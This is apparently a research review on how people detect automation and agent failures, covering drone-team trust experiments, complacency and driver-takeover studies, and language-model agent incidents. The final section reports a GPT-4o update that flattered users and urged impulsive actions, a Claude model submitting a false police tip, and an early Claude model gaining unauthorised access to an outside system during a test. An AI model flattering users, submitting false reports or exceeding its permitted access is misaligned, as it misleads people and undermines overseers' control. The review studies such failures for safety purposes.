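In the ten-mission experiment, participants rated 25 statements on a five-point scale after Missions 4 and 10. McNeese and colleagues concluded that the weakest teams trusted the pilot least, which would count against overtrust as the reason failures went uncorrected, but the evidence is weak. They divided the teams into low-, medium- and high-performing groups, leaving out two teams that scored well but overcame few failures. The groups differed on only one statement about the pilot, which concerned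 willingness to tell it about one's own mistakes. Low-performing teams averaged 3.31, medium-performing teams 4.35 and high-performing teams 3.79, and only the difference between the low and medium groups was significant. One such result among 25 statements could easily be chance. Participants could also be willing to admit mistakes to a machine without trusting it to fly.

McNeese and colleagues also describe the scale inconsistently, with 1 as strong agreement in their methods section and strong disagreement in their results. If the methods section is right, all the differences reverse, and the low-performing teams trusted the pilot more. The version in the results is more believable because it means that members of high-performing teams tended to disagree that chatting with the pilot felt like talking to a real person, as one would expect with such a stilted pilot.

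On the same version, participants were wary of the pilot:

| Statement (5 = strongly agree) | About the pilot | About the human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| I wish I had a good way to keep an eye on this teammate | 4.18 | 3.30 |
| I would let this teammate have complete control over my task | 2.30 | 2.91 |
| I would give this teammate a critical task even if I couldn't monitor it | 2.67 | 3.63 |
| I would give this teammate the benefit of the doubt if someone questioned its motives | 3.21 | 3.76 |

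People who gave these answers don't sound complacent, but they may not monitor the pilot as much as they want to. A photographer who is busy with the camera may not check the altitude, even if they barely trust the pilot.

Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second. Teams also overcame fewer autonomy failures as the missions went on. If overtrust had been the main obstacle, they should have improved as their trust fell, although the later missions may have contained harder failures.

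Some evidence points the other way, but it comes from only two teams. *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which trust stayed roughly constant in low-performing teams and fell in high-performing ones. That would fit the overtrust explanation, since the better teams would have revised their opinion of a faulty pilot. The earlier work, *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2018), examined one high-performing and one low-performing team. With all the groups included, McNeese and colleagues found no significant difference in how trust changed (p = .526). A journal version, *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), also reports a loss of trust across the performance groups.

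In the drone task, the best support for the overtrust explanation comes from Demir and colleagues' own 2021 analysis. They used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to vary together, to turn the questionnaire into a score for trust in the pilot. Participants with moderate trust were on the teams that recovered from the most autonomy failures, and recovery was worse where trust was very high or very low. The trust score explained 12% of the variation in recovery, while measures of how regularly team members sent messages explained 28%.

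Participants rated the pilot after they had experienced its failures, so high trust could be a result of missing those failures rather than a cause. A team that never noticed the pilot's mistakes would have solved few of them and still thought well of it. A team that had struggled unsuccessfully with a confused pilot would have had good reason to distrust it. The analysis also treats each participant's answers as independent, although two teammates share one recovery score, so the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks.

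### Whether anyone measured self-doubt

The published lists of measures for the two experiments include trust, workload and how human the pilot seemed, but not self-confidence. The closest measure is the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire in which people also rate their own performance. But that rating doesn't show whether a navigator would trust their own judgement over the pilot's.

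Participants had reasons to doubt themselves. After every mission in the ten-mission experiment, they saw their team and individual scores beside the averages for everyone who had taken part so far. A photographer who scored below the average for photographers might reasonably suspect their own work first. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues report in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* that the pilot in the training experiment ignored misspelled and unclear messages. Someone whose message had no effect could therefore be right to blame the message, and doing so would not necessarily show a lack of confidence.

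*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) offers some evidence about blame from a different task, in which 31 people guided simulated aircraft past a danger zone with the help of an artificial teammate. Each person completed 24 short trials and could accept, reject or ignore the teammate's recommendations. The researchers varied whether the teammate looked human or mechanical and whether it ranked below, level with or above the participant. Every version had 10% false positives and 10% false negatives.

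People trusted human-like and lower-ranking teammates more, and accepted more of the blame for failures when working with them. Every version of the teammate was equally reliable, so reliability could not explain the differences in trust. At least some of the participants' trust was therefore miscalibrated.

This makes self-blame plausible in the drone task, but it doesn't show that self-blame delayed anyone. Gall and Stanton's participants assigned blame after a trial ended, whereas the photographer had to decide during the flight whether anything had gone wrong. The drone pilot also had no face and wrote stiffly, which should have made people less inclined to excuse it. But it was a peer, and in an earlier robot study that Gall and Stanton review, people took more responsibility for failures when the robot was a peer or subordinate than when it was their supervisor.

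Staying silent is the least studied of the three possibilities in the drone task. A person who noticed the mistake and kept quiet leaves the same chat log as one who noticed nothing.

### Training teams to share information or expect mistakes

The training experiment came closer to testing overtrust, because the researchers tried to change what people expected of the pilot. Johnson and colleagues divided 60 people aged 18 to 33 into 30 teams and assigned ten teams to each of three training conditions. In a single session of about seven hours, each team spent half an hour on slides and 40 minutes on a guided practice mission, then flew five 40-minute missions. Mission 1 had no failures, and each later mission had two. The analysis covered four automation failures and three autonomy failures per team, including the hijacking, and excluded the hybrid failure.

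Control training taught the basic task, with some filler material to make up the time. Coordination training added slides about what information each teammate had and encouraged participants to share essential information. In the practice mission, the pilot also set an example by waiting only 20 seconds, instead of the usual 60, before sending or requesting the information needed for a photograph. The researchers hoped participants would come to match the timing and content of the pilot's messages, a process they call entrainment. All teams flew the scored missions with the ordinary pilot.

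**Calibration training** was meant to lower participants' expectations of the pilot agent without making them give up on it. The slides described the agent as "still in development", prone to mistakes and malfunctions, and requiring persistence to work with. During practice the agent was slow to respond, and a researcher told participants to resend their message because it might be malfunctioning, so they had already practised the remedy for a confused pilot.

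Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with automation failures, because teammates have to pass on missing data promptly. They expected calibration training to help with autonomy failures, because participants would recognise the pilot's mistakes and keep trying to correct them. The results were different:

| Outcome | Difference among the three groups | Coordination compared with control | Calibration compared with control |
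|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy failures overcome | p = .036 | More likely (p = .024) | No improvement found |
| Automation failures overcome | p = .853 | No improvement found | No improvement found |
| Target processing efficiency | p = .041 | Higher (p = .007) | No significant difference (p = .173) |
| Messages pushing information, divided by messages requesting it | p = .016 | Higher (p = .030) | No significant difference (p = .517) |
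| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after Mission 5 | p = .006 | No significant difference (p = .164) | Higher (p = .002) |
| Trust in the pilot on the longer questionnaire | p = .210 | No difference found | No difference found |

Coordination training thus helped with the kind of failure that calibration training was supposed to address. It also increased the share of information that people sent without being asked, which was its immediate aim. The evidence for the efficiency result is probably weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test uses more than 900 target scores but the researchers assigned training to only 30 teams. Teams with coordination training overcame more autonomy failures than control teams, but Johnson and colleagues do not report a direct test against teams with calibration training, so the experiment does not establish which training works better.

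Grimm and colleagues later found that training had no significant overall effect on reorganisation. Coordination training may therefore have improved what people sent without greatly changing how the whole system behaved.

### Why the result is a weak test of overtrust

Warning people that the pilot makes mistakes should help them recognise those mistakes. In the earlier worked example, a teammate who expected more faults needed fewer early departures to suspect one. If overtrust was the main obstacle, the warned teams should have done better, but they showed no improvement. This is modest evidence against the overtrust explanation.

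The warning may not have reduced trust, in which case the experiment can hardly show what happens when overtrust is removed. Johnson and colleagues report a difference between the groups only after Mission 5, when the warned teams trusted the pilot more than the others did. They argue that the warned teams had expected failures and were less disappointed by them. That is reasonable, but the same result could appear if the warned teams had noticed fewer of the pilot's mistakes.

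The longer questionnaire, which asked eight questions about the pilot's benevolence, ability and integrity, did not reproduce the pattern found with the single question. Johnson and colleagues suggest that calibration training affected people's overall impression of trust without changing these more specific judgements. Alternatively, the single-question result may be due to chance, or the longer questionnaire may suit human colleagues better than artificial ones. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the general concern that trust surveys designed for people or for automation may miss what is specific to teams that combine the two.

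Johnson and colleagues' main explanation is that participants could do little with their distrust, because only the pilot could fly the aircraft. Calibrated trust might be more useful where someone can take over the controls or finish the task another way. Bhatti and colleagues' analysis of the same 30 teams fits this account, because people evidently kept working with a pilot they trusted less. Trust in the pilot fell once failures began, but navigators volunteered more information to it. (They report a decrease in such messages in their abstract, but an increase in their detailed results.)

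This explanation is stronger for repair than for recognition, because a wary photographer can't take the controls but can check the altitude earlier. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that calibration training may have helped people identify failures without teaching them how to resolve those failures through communication. The experiment can't test this because the overcome score combines recognition with repair.

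Coordination training may also have helped without improving recognition. If a navigator has learned to send the required altitude and airspeed early, and again before the aircraft arrives, the second message can begin to correct a pilot's misunderstanding of the first, even if the navigator doesn't know anything is wrong. This could work for both comprehension failures, but not for the hijacking, where somebody has to notice the wrong destination. Because the published test combines all three, it doesn't show whether coordination training helped equally with each.

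### How large an effect the experiment could miss

Before recruiting, Johnson and colleagues calculated that 27 teams would give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and they added three more. That calculation was for comparing average scores over five missions, but the test of autonomy failures had only three yes-or-no results per team, or 30 in each training condition.

Suppose, using invented figures, that control teams overcome 50% of autonomy failures and that calibration training raises this to 65%, which would be a useful improvement. With 30 results in each condition, a simple comparison would find that difference statistically significant only about one time in five. The real chance could be even lower, because each team contributed three results, which are not fully independent. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their study may have had too little power to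 detect some effects. The study found no benefit from calibration training, but the training could still have a useful benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

For automation failures, too, the p-value of .853 is no evidence that either training helped, but it doesn't prove that they had no effect. The positive result for coordination training also needs replication, especially since the researchers had predicted a benefit for the other kind of failure.

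### What calibrated trust would look like

Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's reliability. In Missions 2, 3 and 5 of the training experiment, the pilot misbehaved at one target out of 11 or 12. A participant who expected it to behave properly at nine targets out of ten would have been well calibrated, or even slightly too pessimistic. That participant could still miss the one failure, so missing it does not prove overtrust.

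Researchers cannot tell from a rating of 4 out of 5 whether somebody trusts a pilot too much, because no point on the scale corresponds to a particular error rate. They could instead ask participants before each mission to predict at how many of the next 12 targets the pilot will make a mistake. They could then compare the predictions with the schedule of failures and check whether people who expected too few mistakes were also slower to notice them.

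People can't predict which target will go wrong from the error rate alone, even if they estimate it accurately. Labels showing an automated adviser's confidence did not solve the equivalent problem in the earlier experiment. Johnson and colleagues likewise point to research in which calibrated trust was not enough to improve performance. They suggest that people may recognise failures better if they can predict how an algorithm behaves under particular conditions. If people were warned that the drone pilot sometimes leaves before the photographer has reported a good picture, they would know what to watch and when. A general warning that it is prone to mistakes would leave them watching everything while also planning a route or setting a camera.

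## Missing automation and wrong automation: evidence from operators, pilots and drivers

The drone missions could not separate the effect of a fault's visibility from that of its location, but experiments with single operators can vary one at a time. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had people diagnose problems in a simulated process-control system, some of them with an automated aid. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, so that people came to depend on it, and then failed unexpectedly, disappearing for one group and giving wrong advice to another. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

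When the aid was right, it made diagnoses faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Wrong advice and missing advice both made all three worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People whose aid had disappeared took longer but were only modestly less accurate, presumably because they could see they had to make the diagnosis themselves.

The experiment avoids a weakness of earlier comparisons, in which people had more reason to expect one kind of error than the other. But it does not measure detection time. Someone who accepts wrong advice without question may finish sooner than someone who has to start again from the raw readings, so a quick diagnosis can mean the person missed the fault.

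Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid show when it is less confident, but when Tatasciore and colleagues later tested a confidence label, it brought no overall benefit.

### Wrong advice from a simple device

Suppose an aid in a chemical plant reads a few sensors, looks up the pattern in a fixed table and displays "valve leak" when the real problem is a blocked pump. No error message appears, so the operator can discover the mistake only by comparing the advice with the gauges. This is a silent automation failure, like an altitude field stuck at a believable number. It is not an autonomy failure, because the aid has no role of its own in a team and no discretion about what to do.

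The experiment by Wickens and colleagues therefore compared two faults in the same kind of equipment, and the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues compared defects in an agent's work. In both, people did worse with the less visible fault, so visibility seems to matter whether the fault lies in equipment or in an agent's conduct. Neither experiment tested whether an agent's mistakes are harder to recognise than equally visible faults in equipment.

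However, a missing output is not always an explicit fault. If an aid normally offers a diagnosis on every trial, an empty box stands out. But a smoke alarm is normally silent, so one with a flat battery looks the same as a working one when there is no fire. Many of the machines that people monitor at work are also meant to stay silent unless something is wrong.

### Watching a machine while doing other work

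Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people catch the malfunctions that such a machine misses. Forty people flew four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, that share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

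After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at detecting its failures than people with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Anyone looking could evidently see the failures, but people with other work looked less.

The drone task is more like the condition in which people did badly, because both humans have their own work to do while they monitor the pilot. They might miss a wrong altitude even if it would be obvious to someone with nothing else to do.

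*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a similar task and compares people with and without an automated aid on the same events. Eighty students tracked a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid was not completely reliable but the gauges and the map always were.

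The eight trials included 100 events, and the aid failed to announce six of them. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while people without it missed 0.18 (3%). (Skitka also reports 65% accuracy for the aided group on these events, but an average of 2.44 misses would make it 59%.) An event counted as missed only if the person did nothing, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds in the red zone. The score therefore measures noticing much more closely than the overcome score in the drone missions does.

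The aid also recommended a wrong action six times. People followed it 3.92 times on average, or 65% of the time, although an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. This matches the finding that wrong advice does more harm than missing advice. Both faults were silent here, since an event that the aid fails to announce looks like a quiet period, so visibility can't fully explain the difference. A wrong recommendation gives people something to do and may stop them from looking further, while people who receive no recommendation may still notice the event during a routine check of the gauges.

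On average, these participants estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They missed events even though they thought the aid was fallible, which makes it more plausible that drone teams could be wary of their pilot and still overlook its mistakes. Participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds.

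People who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for people who worked without it. Removing the aid would have prevented most of the misses on the six unannounced events but caused more mistakes on the others.

### Surprises in airliners

An airliner's automation can surprise the crew even when nothing has broken. Human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied Airbus A320 pilots in the 1990s, called such events automation surprises. The aircraft's flight computers work in modes, each with its own rules for climbing, descending and turning. The computers can switch modes without a new command from the pilots.

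Suppose the crew expects the aircraft to level off, but the active mode makes it keep descending. The display correctly labels the mode. To catch the problem early, a pilot has to read the label and realise that the mode is not the expected one. Otherwise the crew finds out from the descent itself. No equipment has failed, and the computers have followed their rules, so the event fits neither class of failure well. In the terms of van Paassen and colleagues, it is a coordination failure. Information can be on the screen without making a problem explicit, because a correct label looks normal whether or not it matches what the crew intended.

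### Cars that steer out of their lane

A partially automated car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and intervene when necessary. When the car needs help, it may issue a takeover request, usually a sound or a message. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a silent failure as one in which the car keeps driving and issues no request, although its internal picture no longer matches the road.

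It is often unclear whether such a failure lies in the equipment or in an agent's conduct. In the simulator scenario of *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a car fails to detect a motorcyclist and overtakes across their path. The fault would be in the equipment if dirt on a camera hid the motorcycle, but it would look more like an autonomy failure if the driving software misread a clear picture. The driver sees the same dangerous manoeuvre in both cases. Driving studies therefore provide good evidence on silent failures but little on the difference between equipment and agents.

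Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, timed people's responses to steering failures of different severity. In each 15-second trial, a simulated car drove itself into a bend until a constant steering error began to push it towards one edge of the road. The driver took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The researchers varied the time available, meaning how long the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing. Their estimates for drivers without a distracting task give this average relationship, in seconds:

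time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available

Drivers reacted more slowly to the gentler failure but took over with a larger safety margin. With 3 seconds available, the average driver took over after about 1.6 seconds, leaving 1.4. With 6 seconds available, the average driver took about 3.5 seconds, leaving 2.5.

Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers add up what they see over time, so that a small error seen for a long time counts as much as a large error seen briefly. This resembles how weak observations added up in the earlier worked example. It also means that reaction times for different failures are hard to compare without knowing how much time was available to respond. A drone team that takes two minutes to notice a wrong altitude may be in less trouble than one that takes one minute to notice that the aircraft has left the target.

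In some blocks, drivers also had to listen for target letters and count them. This cut the time left at takeover by only about a tenth of a second, perhaps because counting letters did not take their eyes off the road. About 61% of the predicted variation came from differences among the same driver's responses, and only 35% from differences between drivers. Each drone team met a given kind of failure only a few times, so even perfectly measured detection times from those missions would give only a rough estimate of how quickly a particular team usually notices it.

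Mole's drivers left the road in just 0.25% of trials, but none of the 32 drivers in a simulator study by Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, managed to stay in their lane. The researchers had first recorded how a Volkswagen and a Tesla behaved on a winding country road, then programmed the simulated car to drift into the oncoming lane in a bend, as the real cars had done.

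The drivers' steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. Accident investigators expect 0.6 to 1.2 seconds from a surprised driver who is already steering by hand. The drivers spent part of the extra time putting their hands back on the wheel, which delayed their response rather than their noticing.

Expectation probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Mole and colleagues introduced a steering error in every trial, though some were negligible, so in the terms of the worked example, their participants started out almost certain of a fault. The roads and the time available also differed, so the studies don't show how much expectation matters by itself.

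Paula and colleagues also made the car brake hard for no reason, an error known as phantom braking. Drivers could cancel it by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 failed to do so, although half of the participants had received the kind of information found in a car's manual. Nobody could overlook the braking, but the car may have detected something that the driver hasn't, and pressing the accelerator goes against a driver's habits in an emergency. A driver can therefore notice at once what a machine is doing but take too long to recognise that it is wrong, or recognise the error but use the wrong remedy.

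### Whether a warning helps drivers

In published studies, drivers seem to react more slowly when the car warns them than when it fails silently, which is the opposite of what we would expect if explicit faults were easier to recognise. The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) found average takeover times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Mole and colleagues cite silent steering failures to which drivers responded in only 1 to 2 seconds.

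These figures are a poor comparison because the timing starts at different moments. The journal version of the review counts takeover time from the request until manual driving starts, while researchers time responses to silent failures from the fault. A request may also come well before any danger, and drivers react more slowly when a situation is less urgent. The quick responses that Mole and colleagues cite come from laboratory failures that obviously required steering. A fair test would give drivers the same fault at the same moment with and without a warning, but Mole and colleagues had no warned group.

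Lane keeping is a better measure. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) reports an experiment in which 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning. This was missing automation, but the failure was also silent, because a car on a fairly straight course stays on it for a moment after steering stops. The same review concludes that explicit requests to take over improve drivers' reactions by making them look at the road ahead and the mirrors.

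Drivers who get a warning still have to find out what is wrong. In another experiment in that review, drivers detected 49% of hazards when they had 6 seconds to take over and 29% when they had 3. A blank field in the drone task is more helpful than this kind of alarm because it also shows the photographer which information is missing.

A warning can also come too late to prevent a lane departure, so that the failure is silent while the driver could still correct it. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and another 0.47 seconds before. A driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to respond would already have been out of the lane for about two seconds. Paula and colleagues found that the message to take over the steering appeared only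 after the car had crossed the centre line.

Wang and colleagues tried to make silent failures more visible without an alarm. Each of 48 drivers experienced six failures in a simulator. A display projected onto the view ahead showed boxes around the objects the car had detected, a line for its planned path, both, or neither. When the car failed to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian had no box or the planned path ran straight through them.

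Their analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by increasing drivers' awareness of the situation. Boxes around objects increased awareness the most, and showing the planned path increased trust the most. With four kinds of display and two lighting conditions, only about six drivers saw each combination, so the differences between displays are uncertain. A missing box is also a subtler clue than a blank field on a drone operator's screen, because the driver has to see the pedestrian before noticing that there is no box, and by then may not need the display.

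### What a second observer adds

All of these drivers and operators worked alone. A second person could catch what the first one misses, but each might also leave the checking to the other. Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people had to detect brief flashes on a screen. Those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

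Skitka repeated the gauge and waypoint task with 48 people working alone and 48 crews of two to see what happens when people monitor automation together. In each crew, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

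On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crew size had no significant effect on either number. In a journal article on the experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick conclude that teams and solo performers were equally likely to make each kind of error.

Missing an average of 1.85 events out of six is a miss rate of 31%. If two people each miss 31% of events, watch independently and always speak up, only about 10% of events, or 0.6 of the six, should escape them both. With 48 crews of each size, an improvement that large would probably have shown up in the results. An improvement of half an event could easily have gone undetected, so the experiment does not prove that a second observer is useless.

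It also doesn't show why the crews did no better. The co-pilots may have relied on the pilots, or the multiplication may have kept them too busy to watch. A co-pilot who noticed a gauge in the red also had to tell the pilot within ten seconds. Drone teams had several minutes for each failure, so the time needed to pass on a warning should have mattered much less.

The experiment included three kinds of training. Neither telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction significantly reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed. People who were taught the two typical errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But no training reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed. An instruction gives people an occasion to check, which an unannounced event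 does not. A drone pilot's early departure is more like an unannounced event, which may be one reason a general warning about the pilot's mistakes did not visibly help the teams in the training experiment.

A parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center tested two-pilot crews. According to Skitka, these crews also failed to catch the automation's errors reliably, but the study didn't test pilots working alone, so it can't show whether having a second pilot made a difference.

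People who talk to each other may also come to share a mistake. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026), a review of research on teams at sea, discusses the 2018 collision between the Norwegian warship Helge Ingstad and a tanker. Josten suggests that the bridge team had settled on a wrong picture of the situation and looked for information that confirmed it. Several people who start from the same wrong assumption may notice little more than one person would.

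Unlike Skitka's crews, the two humans in a drone team have different jobs and partly different information. Both can see a wrong altitude on their screens, and either might assume that the other is checking it. When the pilot leaves early, the navigator can hardly act as a second observer unless the photographer says that the picture is missing.

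## Faults in language-model agents: outages, degraded answers and unwanted actions

The experimenters scheduled the drone pilot's failures, so they always knew when a fault began. In language-model agents, a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a task such as editing code or filling in a web form. Their faults are not scheduled, so somebody has to notice a fault and then work out when it began. Companies have published enough dates to do this for a few incidents. Because a company can only describe a fault that somebody noticed, these incidents don't show how often agents fail or how long people usually take to find out.

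### Outages

When a model's servers go down, people who send it a message get an error or no reply. An outage is an automation failure, much like the communication cut in the drone missions, and few people would blame it on the agent's poor judgement.

The fault is explicit only to someone who is there to see it, though. If a developer leaves an agent to work overnight and the connection drops after ten minutes, the error message appears immediately, but the developer detects the fault eight hours later.

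An agent can also guess when it cannot find information. In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people use a web agent to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed. No equipment had broken in this case, but an agent whose search tool stops working could also make an estimate, and the person would then see an ordinary-looking number instead of an obvious fault.

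### Degraded answers

In August 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some of their answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how each one worked:

- From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. The share grew after 29 August, when Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across servers, and reached 16% in the worst hour.
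- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to words that hardly ever belong in the context. A person who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get an obvious syntax error.
- Also from 25 August, new code for choosing the next word triggered a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. The model normally picks from the likeliest words, and the bug sometimes removed the likeliest one of all.

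Engineers had noticed a symptom of the compiler problem in December 2024 and worked around it. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but removing it exposed the deeper bug.

The models had not changed, so these were automation failures that looked like poor conduct. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It did not open an investigation until late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. A few users may have recognised a fault within days, while the company took about three weeks. A single complaint is weak evidence of a fault (it has a low likelihood ratio, in the terms of the earlier worked example) because people also complain about bad answers when every server is working.

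The complaints also contradicted each other, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a long run of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual. The decline did not show up in Anthropic's tests, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The compiler bug came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, so users learned little about the cause by repeating a request.

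The timing of Anthropic's fixes probably depended more on when the investigation began than on how visible each fault was. A stray Thai word is almost as explicit as an error message, and the bug that produced it lasted the shortest time. It ran for eight days, compared with 30 for the routing error and ten for the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5, the first model in which engineers observed it. But all these fixes came on 2 and 4 September, however long the bug had been running. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, which should make a repeat of the Thai-word bug explicit to its engineers.

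### Unwanted conduct

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, to flatter people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began replacing the update with an earlier version on 28 April. This was an autonomy failure because the equipment worked throughout. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's explanation to a good outage postmortem, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug".

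Somebody recognised the problem within three days of the release, which is fast for a fault that one person could easily miss. A reply that praises a bad plan looks much like a reply to a good one. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so many people encountered the new behaviour at once and could compare it with the old. OpenAI could also replace the misbehaving agent, while no drone team could replace its pilot.

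A false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July 2026 went unnoticed by the police for much longer. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the model was assigned to generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page asked the public for information about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as though it might have relevant information.

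This too was an autonomy failure, since no equipment had failed, but the people who set the task share the blame because a model that performs tasks on random live pages will eventually reach a form that it should not submit. The failure was at least partly design-induced, in the terms of van Paassen and colleagues.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four categories of unintended action and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. Anthropic said in Fortune that it was changing the model's training as a remedy, and OpenAI had earlier told its users much the same.

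The police learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic notified them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them. The spam label limited the harm, but it also removed the best chance for an investigator to read the tip and question it.

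### Noticing a fault and reporting it

Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that police complained that Anthropic did not inform them for months. They objected to the delays in both detecting and reporting the tip. The 81 days between the tip and the notification include both delays, and it is impossible to tell from the two dates which was longer. If Anthropic noticed the tip in July, it should have reported it sooner, but if it noticed in October, it needed better monitoring.

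The two delays are easier to separate in an incident from January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected the model to the open internet. The incident therefore involved both an equipment fault and the agent's conduct.

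By the end of July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 stored transcripts for such incidents and found three others. The search, which relied on an AI agent, missed the set of transcripts that contained this one. Staff found those transcripts in August, about seven months after the incident, while preparing records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic published the case on 9 September.

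| Fault | Began | Noticed | Response | Public account or notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August 2025 | By users in early August, by Anthropic in late August | Fix on 4 September | Postmortem on 17 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September | Reversal on 2 September | Postmortem on 17 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 August 2025 | By 4 September | Reversals on 4 and 12 September, for different models | Postmortem on 17 September |
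| Flattering update | 25 April 2025 | By 28 April | Withdrawal from 28 April | Detailed account on 2 May |
| Unauthorised access | January 2026 | August 2026 | Wider search of transcripts | Public account on 9 September |
| False tip | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October | Changes to training | Notification of police on 7 October |

The word "by" marks an upper limit, inferred from the date of the response. Anthropic also posted short notices about the three bugs on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), before the postmortem appeared.

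After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million that might involve internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. A company that stores transcripts can search them again, but the results are only as reliable as the model that reviews the transcripts.

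### How many errors supervisors catch

Researchers can calculate a rate in controlled studies because they know where the errors are. The table's counts for the web agent follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| What people supervised | Errors caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, silent defects | 28 of 71 (39%) | 10.8 minutes per task when resolved |
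| Web agent, flowchart of its steps | 9 of 23 (39%) | 427 seconds per wrong answer |
| Web agent, text linked to evidence | 12 of 23 (52%) | 294 seconds per wrong answer |
| Web agent, list of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 542 seconds per wrong answer |
| Web agent, basic log (later study) | 13 of 24 (54%) | 271 seconds when caught |
| Web agent, log with requirements and assumptions (later study) | 13 of 24 (54%) | 230 seconds when caught |

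In the later study, people were slightly more accurate with the more elaborate interface, but the last two rows show that they caught the same number of wrong answers with either one. The whole gain came from two correct answers that they had mistakenly rejected with the basic log.

The flowchart did worst in the preceding study, perhaps because people judged whether the steps were sensible but overlooked how the agent had carried them out. However, each display had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference, and only 12 people took part.

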